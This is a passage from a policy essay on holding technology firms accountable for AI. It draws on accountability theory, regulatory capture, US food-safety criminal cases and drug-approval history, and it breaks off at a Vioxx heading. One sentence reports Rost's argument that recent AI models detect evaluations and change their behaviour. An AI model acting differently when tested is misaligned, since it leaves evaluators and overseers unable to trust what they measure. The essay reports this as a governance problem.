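# Rebuilding institutional accountability for technology firms to govern AI

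## What it means to hold a large firm to account

A firm is accountable when it must answer to a body that can demand information, judge its conduct and impose consequences. American legislators began to hold large companies accountable in this way in the late nineteenth century, starting with railroads and moving on to banks and food, and later to communications, energy and transport. From the 1970s they lifted many of the controls on airlines, trucking and telecommunications. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes what remains as a hybrid, in which markets are the default and regulation is a correction. Internet companies grew up under this system, as did the companies that now train the most capable AI models, for which the United States still has no comprehensive federal statute. Whether the older kind of accountability would work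 for these companies depends on how it worked in the industries regulated earlier, and assessing that requires a stricter definition of accountability than usual.

### A narrow definition

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), asked whether European Union officials answered to anyone. He found that people used "accountability" to mean openness, fairness, efficiency and good government in general, which made the question impossible to settle. He therefore defined it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament, auditor or superior. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

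Some scholars think that reporting and debate are enough for accountability, but Bovens holds that without at least the possibility of a penalty, the actor is merely handing over information. The penalty need not be imposed, and it need not come from the forum itself. Auditors who find waste, for example, often have to refer the matter to a parliament that can act on it.

Bovens had public bodies in mind. A parliament that delegates power to a minister can ask the minister for an account of how it is used. Nobody delegated power to a manufacturer or a software company in that way, so somebody has to create the obligation to give an account.

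Transparency alone does not make a firm accountable. When a company publishes a safety report, no particular body has to read it, question the people who wrote it or act on it. Voluntary commitments are harder to classify. Bovens allows that an actor can take on the obligation by itself, for example by commissioning an audit that no law requires, but a firm can usually rewrite its own promise. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applied Bovens's conditions to six arrangements that govern AI or serve as models for governing it, and rated the leading AI laboratories' voluntary commitments as "failing". The laboratories chose what to disclose, no forum could make them defend a decision, and nobody could penalise them. When Anthropic revised its own safety policy in May 2025, in ways that outside observers called a weakening, no external body could object. Rost gave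 the top rating to the US Food and Drug Administration's review of medical devices that contain AI, because the agency sees evidence before sale and can later order a recall. These are one analyst's ratings, offered as hypotheses, and the "failing" rating covers only the voluntary commitments, not the state laws that have begun to make some of them mandatory.

Corporate accountability is separate from corporate ethics. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality people admire in an organisation, from accountability as a mechanism through which a forum can call the organisation to account. A firm can employ conscientious engineers and a thoughtful ethics board without anyone outside having a right to an answer, and even an unscrupulous firm can be thoroughly accountable if inspectors can enter its premises.

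### Five questions and one heater

Five questions help to show whether a particular arrangement meets the definition:

1. Does the firm have a binding duty?
2. Can an outsider get the information?
3. Who has authority to act?
4. Does the sanction change what the firm does?
5. Does the arrangement survive changes of government and pressure from the industry?

Suppose a company called Ostley sells two million electric space heaters a year and no other products. Its engineers discover that a plastic clip inside the heater weakens after two winters, and that a few heaters will then catch fire. A metal clip would add $6 to the cost of each heater, or $12 million a year.

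Ostley promises on its website that safety comes first, but this doesn't commit the company to doing anything in particular about the clip. A binding duty would come from a statute passed by a legislature, or from an agency rule made under a statute. Congress often sets the aim and leaves the details to an agency with technical staff. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026), the agency must normally publish a proposal, take public comments (typically for at least 30 days), respond to them and publish a final rule, which can take effect 30 days later. A valid rule then binds Ostley just as a statute would. How much a duty constrains Ostley depends on its wording. Ostley's lawyers could easily dispute what makes a heater "reasonably safe", but they would have much less to dispute if the rule required a clip that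 withstands a stated temperature. A duty to publish a fire-safety plan may not make Ostley replace the plastic clip at all.

The test results are on Ostley's server. Fire investigators see burnt heaters one at a time, in different towns, and may never connect them. An outsider therefore needs either the power to demand records or a law that makes the company report. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition, has broad power to demand records under a statute that allows it to "prosecute any inquiry necessary to its duties". Legislators can also require a third-party audit, in which a body that is neither the firm nor the government examines the firm's compliance.

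The file is useful only to someone who can judge its contents. That is easy with a plastic clip, since anyone with an oven can repeat the test. Rost argues that frontier AI is harder to judge because recent models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour, and that even full access to a model's weights and training logs would not solve this.

Authority to act can apply before a product reaches buyers or afterwards. Under approval before sale, Ostley may not sell the heater until a public authority has judged the evidence for it sufficient. The company carries the burden of proof and loses money while it waits, so it has a strong incentive to produce the tests. Under after-the-fact enforcement, Ostley sells first, and penalties, recalls or damages follow once somebody shows a breach or a harm, so delay favours the company. Approval before sale is compatible with Bovens's description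 of accountability as retrospective, because an applicant has to justify work it has already done. Bovens also counts a forum's veto among the possible consequences.

Acting early and acting late both have drawbacks. Carvão and colleagues apply the Collingridge dilemma to AI. Early on, regulators can still steer a technology but do not know what it will do, and by the time they know, changing it has become expensive. Other bodies have expertise but no authority at any stage. Rost's example is the UK's AI Security Institute, whose staff test frontier models but cannot force a laboratory to provide a model and cannot block its release.

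Courts give authority to people injured by the product. *Built to Blame*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, explains that the central question in a product liability case is whether the product was defective in its manufacture, design or warnings, not whether its maker behaved unreasonably. A family whose house burned down would have to show that the clip was badly designed. If Ostley sold a service instead, the family would have to show that the company owed them a duty of care and breached it. A heater is plainly a product, but courts have not settled whether to treat AI as one. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, a bill that would class AI systems as products. The UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* lists individuals, groups of plaintiffs, and state and federal attorneys general among those who could sue under the bill.

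Suppose the agency has a one-in-four chance each year of catching Ostley, and would fine it $20 million. The expected fine is 0.25 × $20 million, or $5 million a year, against a saving of $12 million, so a manager who looks only at the money keeps the plastic clip. The fine would have to exceed $48 million, or the chance of detection 60 percent, before keeping the clip lost the firm money. A ban on sales or a penalty on the manager personally is harder to treat as a running cost.

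However, the right person to hold responsible is difficult to find, because a designer chose the clip, a buyer picked the supplier and an executive read the memo. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A forum can avoid it by punishing the company as a whole or by holding the person at the top responsible for everything, though Bovens thinks it fairest to judge each individual on what they did.

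Many government cases end in a consent order, a binding settlement in which the firm accepts duties to end the case and faces penalties for breaching them. Once a court enters the settlement, it is called a consent decree. Ostley might agree to fit metal clips and let an outside engineer inspect the factory every year. That could do more than a fine because the duties continue after publicity fades, but someone has to keep checking that the firm complies. The FTC says it monitors all of its orders.

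A new president may then want fewer rules. To repeal the heater rule, agency officials must generally go through notice and comment again, which gives it some protection, but there are quicker routes. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can overturn a rule by a fast-track resolution or bar an agency from spending money to enforce it, and that judges can vacate a rule that exceeds the agency's statutory power or that they find arbitrary. The White House also reviews significant rules from most agencies before publication, and President Trump has added a "ten-for-one rule" for new regulations. An administration could even leave the heater rule in place and dismiss the inspectors who enforce it.

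If one state insists on metal clips, Ostley can also ask Congress for a weaker national standard that stops states from going further. When federal law displaces state law in this way, it is called preemption. Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023), in *Federal Preemption*, distinguish express preemption, which Congress writes into the statute, from implied preemption, which courts infer when federal regulation fills a field or when a state law conflicts with it. Supporters of preemption want expert agencies to write one set of rules for a national market. Opponents want states to be able to experiment, and they value state lawsuits for compensating injured people and covering what federal regulators missed. Preemption might well improve accountability if it replaced fifty weaker duties with a strong federal one, but it would reduce accountability if it barred state law and put little in its place.

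### Does regulation bind firms or protect them?

The public-interest theory of regulation holds that governments step in because the public wants them to correct markets that work badly or unfairly. For example, buyers cannot see the clip, and the neighbours never agreed to the risk of fire. In *Theories of Economic Regulation*, Posner (1974) argued that this view rested on two convenient assumptions, that markets are fragile and that government intervention costs almost nothing. If the theory were right, he wrote, regulation would be concentrated in monopolies and in industries that impose large costs on outsiders, but governments also controlled prices or entry in trucking, taxis and airlines. He also objected that no one had explained how a general sense of the public good becomes legislation.

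George Stigler offered the best-known alternative in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), arguing that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry", which then benefits from it. A state can give an industry subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. The few firms that stand to gain a great deal from such favours organise to get them, while each voter loses too little to bother finding out about them or organising against them. If every model of heater must pass a $3 million test, the test adds $1.50 to the cost of each heater for Ostley, which sells two million, and $150 for a newcomer that sells 20,000. Ostley may therefore support the rule.

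Stigler had limited evidence for his thesis. He compared the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s and found looser limits where farmers had more trucks, where roads were better, and where railroads hauled freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks. He took the last result as a sign of the railroads' influence. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, report another explanation, which is that thinly populated states have long rail hauls and heavy trucks endanger fewer people there. They add that Stigler's theory fits poorly with later events. Congress and regulators opened airlines and trucking to competition, and industry failed to stop a wave of environmental rules.

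Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. It need not involve bribery. Carvão and colleagues point to firms' greater expertise, officials who move between agency and industry, and firms' power over what reaches the agenda. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think critics diagnose it far too readily. They ask for a stated, testable account of the public interest, and evidence that policy moved away from it towards the industry and that the industry intended this and helped bring it about. Their distinction between strong and weak capture is probably even more useful. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or a wholly new regime. Under weak capture, the industry has reduced the benefits of regulation without eliminating them, which is a reason to repair the agency rather than abolish it.

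Anyone who proposes older institutions as a model for AI assumes that those institutions did bind large firms. Carpenter and Moss support that assumption, crediting regulation with safer food and bank deposits, cleaner air and water, and fewer road hazards. Others think the old regimes often protected established companies and kept useful products from people who wanted them. Stigler observed that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the airline industry, had not admitted one new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Carpenter and Moss concede that this agency is the closest to a proven case of capture, though they have doubts about that case too. Posner counted the regulation of new drugs among the schemes that economists could not justify as increasing wealth or fairness. In the debate over AI, Carvão and colleagues find that one camp credits light rules in the 1990s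 with the growth of the internet, while another blames light rules for the harms of social media.

Both camps can be right about the same rule. The $3 million test might get the metal clip into every heater and also put Ostley's smaller rivals out of business. Carrigan and Coglianese criticise Stigler for assuming that what helps an industry must hurt the public. The ten cases that follow, from the food laws of 1906 to the AI bills of late 2026, test both claims.

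## Food: the 1906 laws and the criminal liability of company officers

On 30 June 1906 President Theodore Roosevelt signed two laws that worked in nearly opposite ways. The Meat Inspection Act put federal inspectors inside slaughterhouses and barred packers from shipping meat to another state without the inspectors' mark. The Pure Food and Drug Act let companies sell first. Federal chemists then tested samples, and the government could seize adulterated or mislabelled products or prosecute the seller.

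### How Congress came to act

In the late nineteenth century, Americans increasingly lived in cities and bought their food from strangers. In the same years, according to the economic historian Marc Law, manufacturers learned to stretch maple syrup with glucose and hide decay with preservatives. Shoppers who dislike a jam can switch brands, but they cannot taste whether a preservative is slowly harming them, so a seller who uses a harmful one loses few customers to competitors. Many states passed pure-food laws, but federal bills kept failing because interest groups could not agree on their terms.

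Harvey Wiley, chief chemist at the Department of Agriculture, had lobbied for a federal law for years. In 1902 he began feeding a dozen young volunteers meals dosed with borax, and later with formaldehyde and other preservatives, and recorded how ill they became. Newspapers called them the Poison Squad. The trials were weak by modern standards, with few subjects and no separate comparison group, but they got people arguing about what was in their food.

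Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* (1906), set in the Chicago stockyards, turned meat into a scandal. Sinclair was a socialist who wanted readers to care about the workers, but they cared mostly about the filthy meat. Roosevelt sent Charles Neill, the federal labor commissioner, and James Reynolds, a social reformer, to inspect the stockyards. Their report confirmed much of the filth Sinclair had described. Roosevelt sent it to Congress in early June, while the packers' allies in the House were resisting a strong bill, and Congress passed both food laws within the month.

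### Inspection in the plant and prosecution after sale

The meat law required inspectors to examine each animal before and after slaughter, set sanitary standards for the buildings and provided for continuous inspection of processing. In effect, each carcass needed approval before sale. An inspector who saw something wrong could withhold the inspection mark without first persuading a court, and the plant had to stop if the inspectors left.

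Enforcing the Pure Food and Drug Act was much harder. Wiley's Bureau of Chemistry, which later became the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had to find suspect goods among everything on sale, analyse them and take a case to court. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the law did not cover false claims about what a medicine could cure. Congress amended the law the next year, but prosecutors then had to prove that the seller intended to defraud. Law finds that makers of patent medicines largely escaped control until Congress replaced the Act in 1938. The record on food was better. Federal investigators helped manufacturers make canned and processed foods more reliable, and from 1934 Gulf coast shrimp packed under the agency's supervision was labelled as such.

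Continuous inspection can miss hazards that inspectors have no way to detect, even when they have complete access and the power to stop production. For most of the twentieth century, meat inspectors relied on sight, touch and smell, which can catch a diseased carcass but not salmonella. The Department of Agriculture did not require meat plants to plan for and test for such bacteria until 1996, three years after contaminated hamburgers killed four children.

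### Did the packers want to be inspected?

The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963) that the big packers welcomed federal inspection. A government mark reassured foreign buyers, and small competitors found the standards harder to afford. Law writes that Kolko saw the Pure Food and Drug Act similarly, as a law that national manufacturers wanted to use against local ones. *The Strategic Use of Public Policy* (Wood 2012) likewise shows that many food and drug makers worked for the act's passage. The historians Clayton Coppin and Jack High put more weight on Wiley, who was building a permanent role for his bureau.

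The Senate's version of the meat bill would have charged the packers for the inspectors and required them to print dates on their cans. After they lobbied the House, taxpayers paid for the inspectors instead, and the date requirement was dropped.

However, much of the earlier pressure for meat inspection had come from the packers' opponents. Law notes that local butchers and eastern slaughterhouses had sought state and federal inspection laws because they feared competition from the large Midwestern firms. Libecap and Law (2003), in *Corruption and Reform?*, trace both 1906 Acts to new technology and a national market, which unsettled producers, consumers and officials. In later work they concluded that public alarm, which journalists stirred up at the last minute, strongly influenced when Congress acted. This explanation seems more convincing than Kolko's account or the schoolbook story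 that Sinclair shamed Congress into acting. It also makes the packers' success look like what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, since the packers won concessions but inspection went ahead.

Food law can also help an industry and the public. As Law points out, an honest company and its customers both gain when a law exposes cheats.

### Convicting the president of the company

When Congress rewrote the food and drug law in 1938, a House committee complained that some manufacturers regarded the old penalties as "a license fee for the conduct of an illegitimate business". The new Act increased the penalties and applied them to "any person" who broke it. The courts developed the responsible corporate officer doctrine from those two words. Under this doctrine, a jury can convict an executive who had the power to prevent a food or drug violation, without proof that the executive intended or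 knew about it.

The leading early case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Dotterweich was president and general manager of Buffalo Pharmacal, which bought drugs from manufacturers, repacked them and shipped them under its own label. Prosecutors charged him and the company over shipments of adulterated and misbranded drugs. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich, although nobody claimed he knew about the shipments. An appeals court reversed the conviction, reasoning that Congress had meant to punish only the company.

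The Supreme Court restored the conviction by five votes to four. Justice Felix Frankfurter pointed out that a company can act only through people, that the 1906 law had already covered those people, and that Congress had set out to toughen the law in 1938. He concluded that everyone with a "responsible share" in the illegal shipment was guilty. He admitted that this could be hard on someone who did not know of any wrongdoing, but reasoned that somebody had to bear the risk, and that executives could at least find out what they were shipping, while customers were helpless. He declined to say which employees had a responsible share and left that to the good sense of prosecutors, judges and juries. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, arguing that guilt is personal. He wrote that Congress had to say so clearly if it wanted to make criminals of officers who neither took part in an offence nor knew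 of it, and that the Act did not mention corporate officers.

Unlike Dotterweich, who ran a small business, John Park was president of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the FDA wrote to him about rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. Late in 1971 inspectors spent 12 days in the Baltimore warehouse, where they found rat and mouse droppings along the walls and a hole gnawed in a bale of lime Jell-O. The agency wrote to Park again, and in March 1972 inspectors found improvements but also more contaminated food. Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial and testified that he had given the job of sanitation to dependable people and could not have done anything more constructive. The jury convicted him on all five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

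In *United States v. Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction and explained that prosecutors must prove that the company committed a violation, that the officer's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent it or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. A job title alone is not enough. An officer can argue that he was powerless, because Congress did not demand what is "objectively impossible". He must produce some evidence of this, but prosecutors must still prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power.

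Park never asked for a jury instruction on impossibility, and it might not have helped him. The justices remarked that a president might be unable to control daily conditions in 874 shops and still be able to deal with rats in 16 warehouses. The 1970 letter also damaged his defence that he had relied on his staff. Largely the same people looked after sanitation in both cities, so he already knew that the arrangement had failed once. Justice Potter Stewart dissented with two colleagues. He agreed with the majority's standard, which he read as requiring negligence, but he thought the trial judge had in effect told the jurors to find Park guilty if they decided that he was guilty.

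### Three months for eggs, 28 years for peanuts

Unlike Dotterweich and Park, Jack DeCoster and his son Peter went to prison. Jack owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens, and Peter was its chief operating officer. From 2006 some tests of the hens and barns were positive for salmonella, and positive results became more frequent, but the company tested its eggs only once before July 2010. In 2010 about 56,000 Americans fell ill after eating contaminated eggs, according to an official estimate. FDA inspectors traced the outbreak to Quality Egg and found live rodents in the laying areas and manure piled to the rafters near one of the barns.

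Both men pleaded guilty to the misdemeanour, and the judge sentenced each to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine. On appeal they argued that the Constitution forbade prison for someone who had not known that the eggs were contaminated. The government had already conceded that it had found nobody at the company who knew about the contamination.

In *United States of America v. Austin DeCoster* (2016), the Eighth Circuit upheld the sentences by two votes to one. Judge Diana Murphy wrote that the law punished the DeCosters for their own failure to prevent the violation, not for what their employees had done, and that three months was a fairly small penalty. Judge Raymond Gruender agreed only because the two men had been negligent, and he thought *Park* required negligence. Judge Arlen Beam, dissenting, objected to imprisoning people for "almost wholly nonculpable conduct" and noted that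 Dotterweich and Park had received only fines or probation. Because two judges relied on negligence, the decision gives little support to the idea that an executive can go to prison merely for holding an office.

The case also showed that bribery can undermine on-site inspection. Quality Egg employees had bribed a Department of Agriculture inspector to release eggs held back for poor quality, and the company admitted to the bribery as a separate felony.

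Prosecutors had much stronger evidence against Stewart Parnell, who ran the Peanut Corporation of America. Salmonella in its products made more than 700 people ill in 2008 and 2009, and investigators linked nine deaths to the outbreak. Emails and laboratory records showed that the company had shipped peanut products despite positive tests and had sent customers false certificates. A jury convicted Parnell in 2014 of conspiracy, fraud and shipping adulterated food with intent to defraud or mislead. That intent turns the shipping offence from a misdemeanour into a felony. The judge sentenced him to 28 years, compared with the three months each DeCoster served, and gave his brother Michael, a food broker, 20 years.

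Parnell's company tested its products, and the results helped to convict him, while the DeCosters hardly tested their eggs and could truthfully say that they did not know of the contamination. If prosecutors always had to prove knowledge, executives would be safer not looking for problems. The responsible corporate officer doctrine removes much of that advantage, because ignorance is no defence for someone who had the power to find out.

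### Is it fair, and does anyone use it?

Business groups have opposed the doctrine for decades. In 1948 the Senate voted to limit criminal liability under the Act to wilful or grossly negligent violations, but negotiators from the two houses dropped the change. The National Association of Manufacturers, the Chamber of Commerce, the drug industry's trade association and the libertarian Cato Institute filed briefs supporting the DeCosters. Bill Marler, a lawyer who represents people made ill by food, told Bloomberg Law he thought the outcome was fair given the scale of the outbreak.

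Murphy's objection in *Dotterweich* still has force. A criminal conviction carries a stigma that a civil fine does not, and a manager of thousands of people cannot watch them all. But the defence of impossibility deals with the worst cases, and the law places the burden on people who chose the job and earn more because of the responsibility. On balance, a short sentence for negligence seems defensible, but a long one would require proof of knowledge.

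Prosecutors seldom use the doctrine, and prison sentences are even rarer. The Eighth Circuit cited as precedents a three-month sentence from 1943, also for bad eggs, and a nine-month sentence from 2011. When three executives of the company that made the painkiller OxyContin pleaded guilty under the doctrine in 2007, they received probation. This restraint protects executives from overzealous prosecution, as Frankfurter hoped. It also means that an executive can reasonably expect never to be charged, and that the few who are charged can ask why prosecutors chose them.

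### Ingredients that companies clear for themselves

Officers are liable only if their company has broken a rule, and in 1958 Congress created an exemption from one of the most important rules in food law. A company must get the FDA's approval before it uses a new food additive, unless qualified experts generally recognise the substance as safe (GRAS). The exemption made sense for vinegar and pepper, but companies can also decide for themselves that a new ingredient qualifies, without telling the FDA. PBS News' *What additives are in your food?* (2026) reports that they have been able to do this for nearly 70 years.

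Regulators may then learn about an ingredient only after people fall ill. In 2022 hundreds of customers reported illness after eating a lentil dish sold by Daily Harvest, and the company blamed the ingredient tara flour. The FDA concluded in 2024 that tara flour did not qualify for the exemption.

In March 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, directed the FDA to explore ending self-declaration altogether. The agency proposed a milder change, as NutraIngredients' *FDA proposes mandatory GRAS notifications* (2026) explains. Under FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2026), published on 11 August 2026, companies would still reach their own conclusions about safety but would have to notify the agency of the basis for them. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Self-GRAS No More?* (2026), a law firm commentary, stresses that companies could start selling before they file a notice and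 continue while officials review it. For ingredients already on the market, Beveridge & Diamond's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?* (2026) describes a temporary shortcut that would not initially require safety data.

The consumer group CSPI (2026) called the proposal an important step but said it lacks clear means of enforcement and leaves a major gap for the thousands of chemicals already in use. CSPI also supported a New York bill, awaiting the governor's signature in August 2026, that would make companies disclose their safety evidence. Some commentators doubt that Congress gave the FDA power to demand the notices in the proposal, and the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory expects a serious court challenge.

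The public can comment until 9 December 2026, so the old system remains in force. According to Manatt's *FDA Closing the GRAS Loophole?* (2026), a final rule would take effect 60 days after publication, and companies would have another 18 months to comply. Even if the FDA finished the rule as soon as comments closed, compliance would not be due before August 2028. Officials would then know far more about what is in food, but they still could not hold an ingredient back while they checked it.

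### What an AI executive could answer for

Courts could not directly apply the food cases to AI, because an officer's guilt depends on a violation by the company. An inspector can document a food violation by photographing mouse droppings in flour. It is much harder to decide whether a company has committed a violation when its model gives dangerous advice once in a million conversations, and experts disagree about how much care is reasonable in building a model. A legislature would probably do better to define narrower offences, such as releasing a model without a required test, concealing the result or failing to report a serious incident.

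Prosecutors would also need to identify someone with the power to prevent the offence. That was easy in Park's case, because the company's bylaws gave him general supervision as chief executive and he admitted that he was responsible for the whole operation. An AI company might have one executive in charge of training, another in charge of products and a head of safety who only gives advice. The head of safety could fairly claim to lack that power, but the chief executive could not. A statute could remove any doubt by requiring the company to name the person who can stop a release.

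Impossibility would be a strong defence to a charge of failing to prevent every harmful output. No developer can guarantee what a model will say in every conversation, so a duty to prevent them all would be unfair and most prosecutions would fail. The defence would be weak if the charge concerned testing or the decision to release a model. The Court's remark about shops and warehouses applies here too. An executive who cannot control each output can still make sure that staff run the required tests, and can delay a release when the results are bad.

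Many companies build products on models they did not train, which further complicates liability. The 1938 Act protects a seller who received goods in good faith with a signed guarantee from the supplier that they were lawful. A similar rule for AI would leave liability with the developer, who knows most about the model, but it would have to exclude sellers who altered the model's safeguards.

Personal liability also depends on inspection. FDA officials could write the letter that undermined Park's defence because they had the right to inspect a warehouse. If nobody outside an AI company can examine its tests and records, prosecutors will mostly hear of violations from whistleblowers or after an accident. The threat of prosecution might also lead some executives to write less down, so the law would have to require companies to keep records as well as punish failures.

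A milder option is to make executives personally certify compliance, as the Federal Trade Commission later required of Facebook. If an executive knowingly signs a false statement, prosecutors can use it as proof of intent, which they would otherwise have to look for in emails.

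## Drugs: approval before sale

Drug companies face a stricter rule than most food companies. They must convince the FDA that a new medicine is safe and effective before they sell it, so they earn nothing from it until they do. Congress created this system in two steps, in 1938 and 1962, each after a drug had done terrible harm.

### An elixir with no alcohol in it

Sulfanilamide was an early treatment for streptococcal infections, and doctors had used it safely for some time as a tablet or powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the South wanted it as a liquid. According to Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981), the company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for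 flavour, appearance and smell but not for toxicity, and Massengill sent out 633 shipments. A few animal tests, or a search of the medical journals, would have revealed the danger.

The patients, many of them children with sore throats, died of kidney failure after one to three weeks of severe pain. Akst's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* puts the number of deaths at 105. Massengill's first telegrams asked druggists and doctors to return the product without mentioning that it could kill, and the company sent a stronger warning only when the FDA insisted. Almost all of the agency's 239 inspectors and chemists then searched for the bottles, one of which turned up on a patient's grave. With help from local officials, they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons.

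In 1937 a company could legally sell an untested or even poisonous drug. The FDA could seize Massengill's elixir only because the word "elixir" implied a solution in alcohol and the product contained none, so the label was false. If the company had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no authority to recover it. According to EBSCO's *Prescription Elixir Causes More than One Hundred Deaths*, the company paid the maximum fine of $26,000, or about $250 for each death.

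Bills to replace the 1906 Act had been stuck in Congress for years. The deaths led Congress to act and to add a section on new drugs. U.S. Congress' *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938) required the seller of a new drug to file an application with full reports of its safety tests, a list of ingredients, the proposed label and a description of the manufacturing process. Officials could refuse the application if the tests were inadequate or did not show that the drug was safe.

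However, if officials did nothing, the company could start selling the drug on the sixtieth day after filing its application. They could refuse the application or postpone that date, but they could not postpone it beyond 180 days. The company also did not have to show that the drug worked.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the FDA a month earlier. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) reports that the agency then had seven full-time and four part-time reviewers for all new drug applications, so a drug could easily reach the market because nobody had read its application in time.

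Kelsey told Merrell at the end of the sixty days that its evidence was not good enough. She thought the company had not shown thalidomide to be safe, though she did not necessarily think it was dangerous. Each time Merrell submitted more material, a new sixty-day period began, and she again found the material inadequate. Early in 1961 she read a British doctor's letter about nerve damage in patients who took the drug, and she asked Merrell for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy. The company complained to her superiors. That November, doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to babies born with severely shortened limbs, and Merrell withdrew the application in March 1962.

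*US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* attributes more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide to the drug. Thalidomide also reached some Americans, because the 1938 Act exempted drugs that experts were still investigating. Merrell gave it to doctors across the country in what the company called a clinical trial, and about 20,000 patients took it. *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* reports that the FDA identified 17 American babies with thalidomide-linked defects.

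Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over its prices. Publicity about Kelsey rescued his struggling bill, although its price controls did not survive. U.S. Congress' *Drug Amendments of 1962* (1962) required the agency to approve a drug before a company could sell it. The agency had 180 days to approve the drug or offer the company a hearing, and if officials were slow, the drug now stayed off the market instead of going on sale by default.

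The amendments also required "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, which Congress defined as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. In a controlled trial, researchers compare patients who take the drug with similar patients who take a dummy pill or an existing treatment. Without that comparison, a doctor cannot tell whether patients recovered because of the drug or would have recovered anyway. Congress also let the agency demand animal results before a company tested a drug on people, and it required investigators to obtain patients' consent, though with broad exceptions.

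The thalidomide case supports only some of these changes. The drug was unsafe, and a determined reviewer had kept it off the market under the old law. The case justifies ending automatic approval and controlling trials more tightly, but the effectiveness rule needs a separate justification. The usual one is that patients can be harmed if they take a safe but useless medicine instead of one that works.

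Congress applied that rule to older drugs too, so the FDA had to reconsider everything it had cleared for safety alone between 1938 and 1962. From 1966, panels of experts at the National Academy of Sciences examined the evidence for these products. By 1984, the FDA had found 2,225 of 3,443 products effective and 1,051 ineffective, with 167 still pending. Nearly a third of the products had therefore been on sale for years without good evidence that they worked.

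Some companies fought the review. One, which sold products containing citrus bioflavonoid, offered no well-controlled studies but argued that a "grandfather" clause exempted its products from the new standard. In 1973 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument because the clause did not protect drugs that had been sold under an application. Even with the courts' support, the agency took about two decades to apply the new standard to old products, and companies earned money from most of the ineffective ones in the meantime.

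### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

Merck's painkiller Vioxx went through every stage of the modern process. Older painkillers such as naproxen block an enzyme that drives inflammation, but they can cause ulcers because they also block a related enzyme that helps protect the stomach lining. In the early 1990s Merck's chemists looked for a molecule that would block only the inflammation enzyme. They tested candidates in cells and then in animals, and chose the one that became Vioxx.

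Before testing a drug on people, a company must send the FDA its animal results and a plan for the trials. It can begin after 30 days unless the agency objects, so it does not need explicit approval at this stage. In Phase 1, researchers usually give the drug to a few dozen healthy volunteers to learn how the body handles it and what dose is tolerable. In Phase 2, they look for signs of benefit in perhaps a few hundred patients with the disease. Phase 3 trials are larger, often with thousands of patients, and compare the drug with a placebo or an established treatment. Most drugs that enter Phase 1 never reach the market.

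Merck applied for approval of Vioxx in November 1998. An application for a new drug contains data on individual patients as well as the company's summaries, so the FDA's physicians and statisticians can repeat the analysis. Inspectors can visit the factory and the clinics that ran the trials. For difficult decisions, the agency also consults a committee of outside experts, as it did for Vioxx in April 1999. The FDA approved the drug that May for osteoarthritis, menstrual pain and other acute pain. Roughly 5,000 people had taken it in the trials.

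Approval covers particular uses and a particular label. Doctors can prescribe the drug for other uses, but the company may not promote those uses. After launch, the company must keep records and report harm it learns of, and doctors and patients can also send reports. These reports work well for detecting rare and distinctive injuries but badly for detecting an increase in something common, because a doctor whose 70-year-old patient has a heart attack has little reason to suspect a painkiller.

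### Why companies comply

The heater company described earlier could weigh an uncertain fine against the cost of a better clip. A drug company can't make that kind of calculation before approval because it has no sales to weigh against a fine. Vioxx brought in about $2.5 billion in 2003, and at that rate each month's delay in approval would have cost Merck about $200 million in sales.

The company also has to produce the evidence. Kelsey could hold up thalidomide without proving that it caused birth defects, which nobody in the United States knew at the time. If she had needed proof of harm, Merrell would have been selling the drug for months before the German and Australian reports. But the company also designs and pays for the trials that its revenue depends on. Reviewers can limit this conflict of interest by discussing the design beforehand and examining the raw data, but they can't remove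 it.

Approval is also not enough to make a drug profitable. A patient usually needs a doctor to prescribe it and an insurer to pay for it, and both can ask for better evidence than the FDA did. In June 2021 the agency approved Aduhelm, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, although none of its outside advisers had voted to accept the one favourable trial as primary evidence that the drug worked. Biogen first priced it at $56,000 a year. Many doctors would not prescribe it, and in 2022 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, restricted coverage to patients in clinical trials. Biogen gave up the drug in 2024.

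These conditions are unusual. A drug has a fixed composition and an intended use, and a trial can measure whether patients improve, whereas an AI developer can change a model weekly and offer it for almost anything.

### Vioxx after approval

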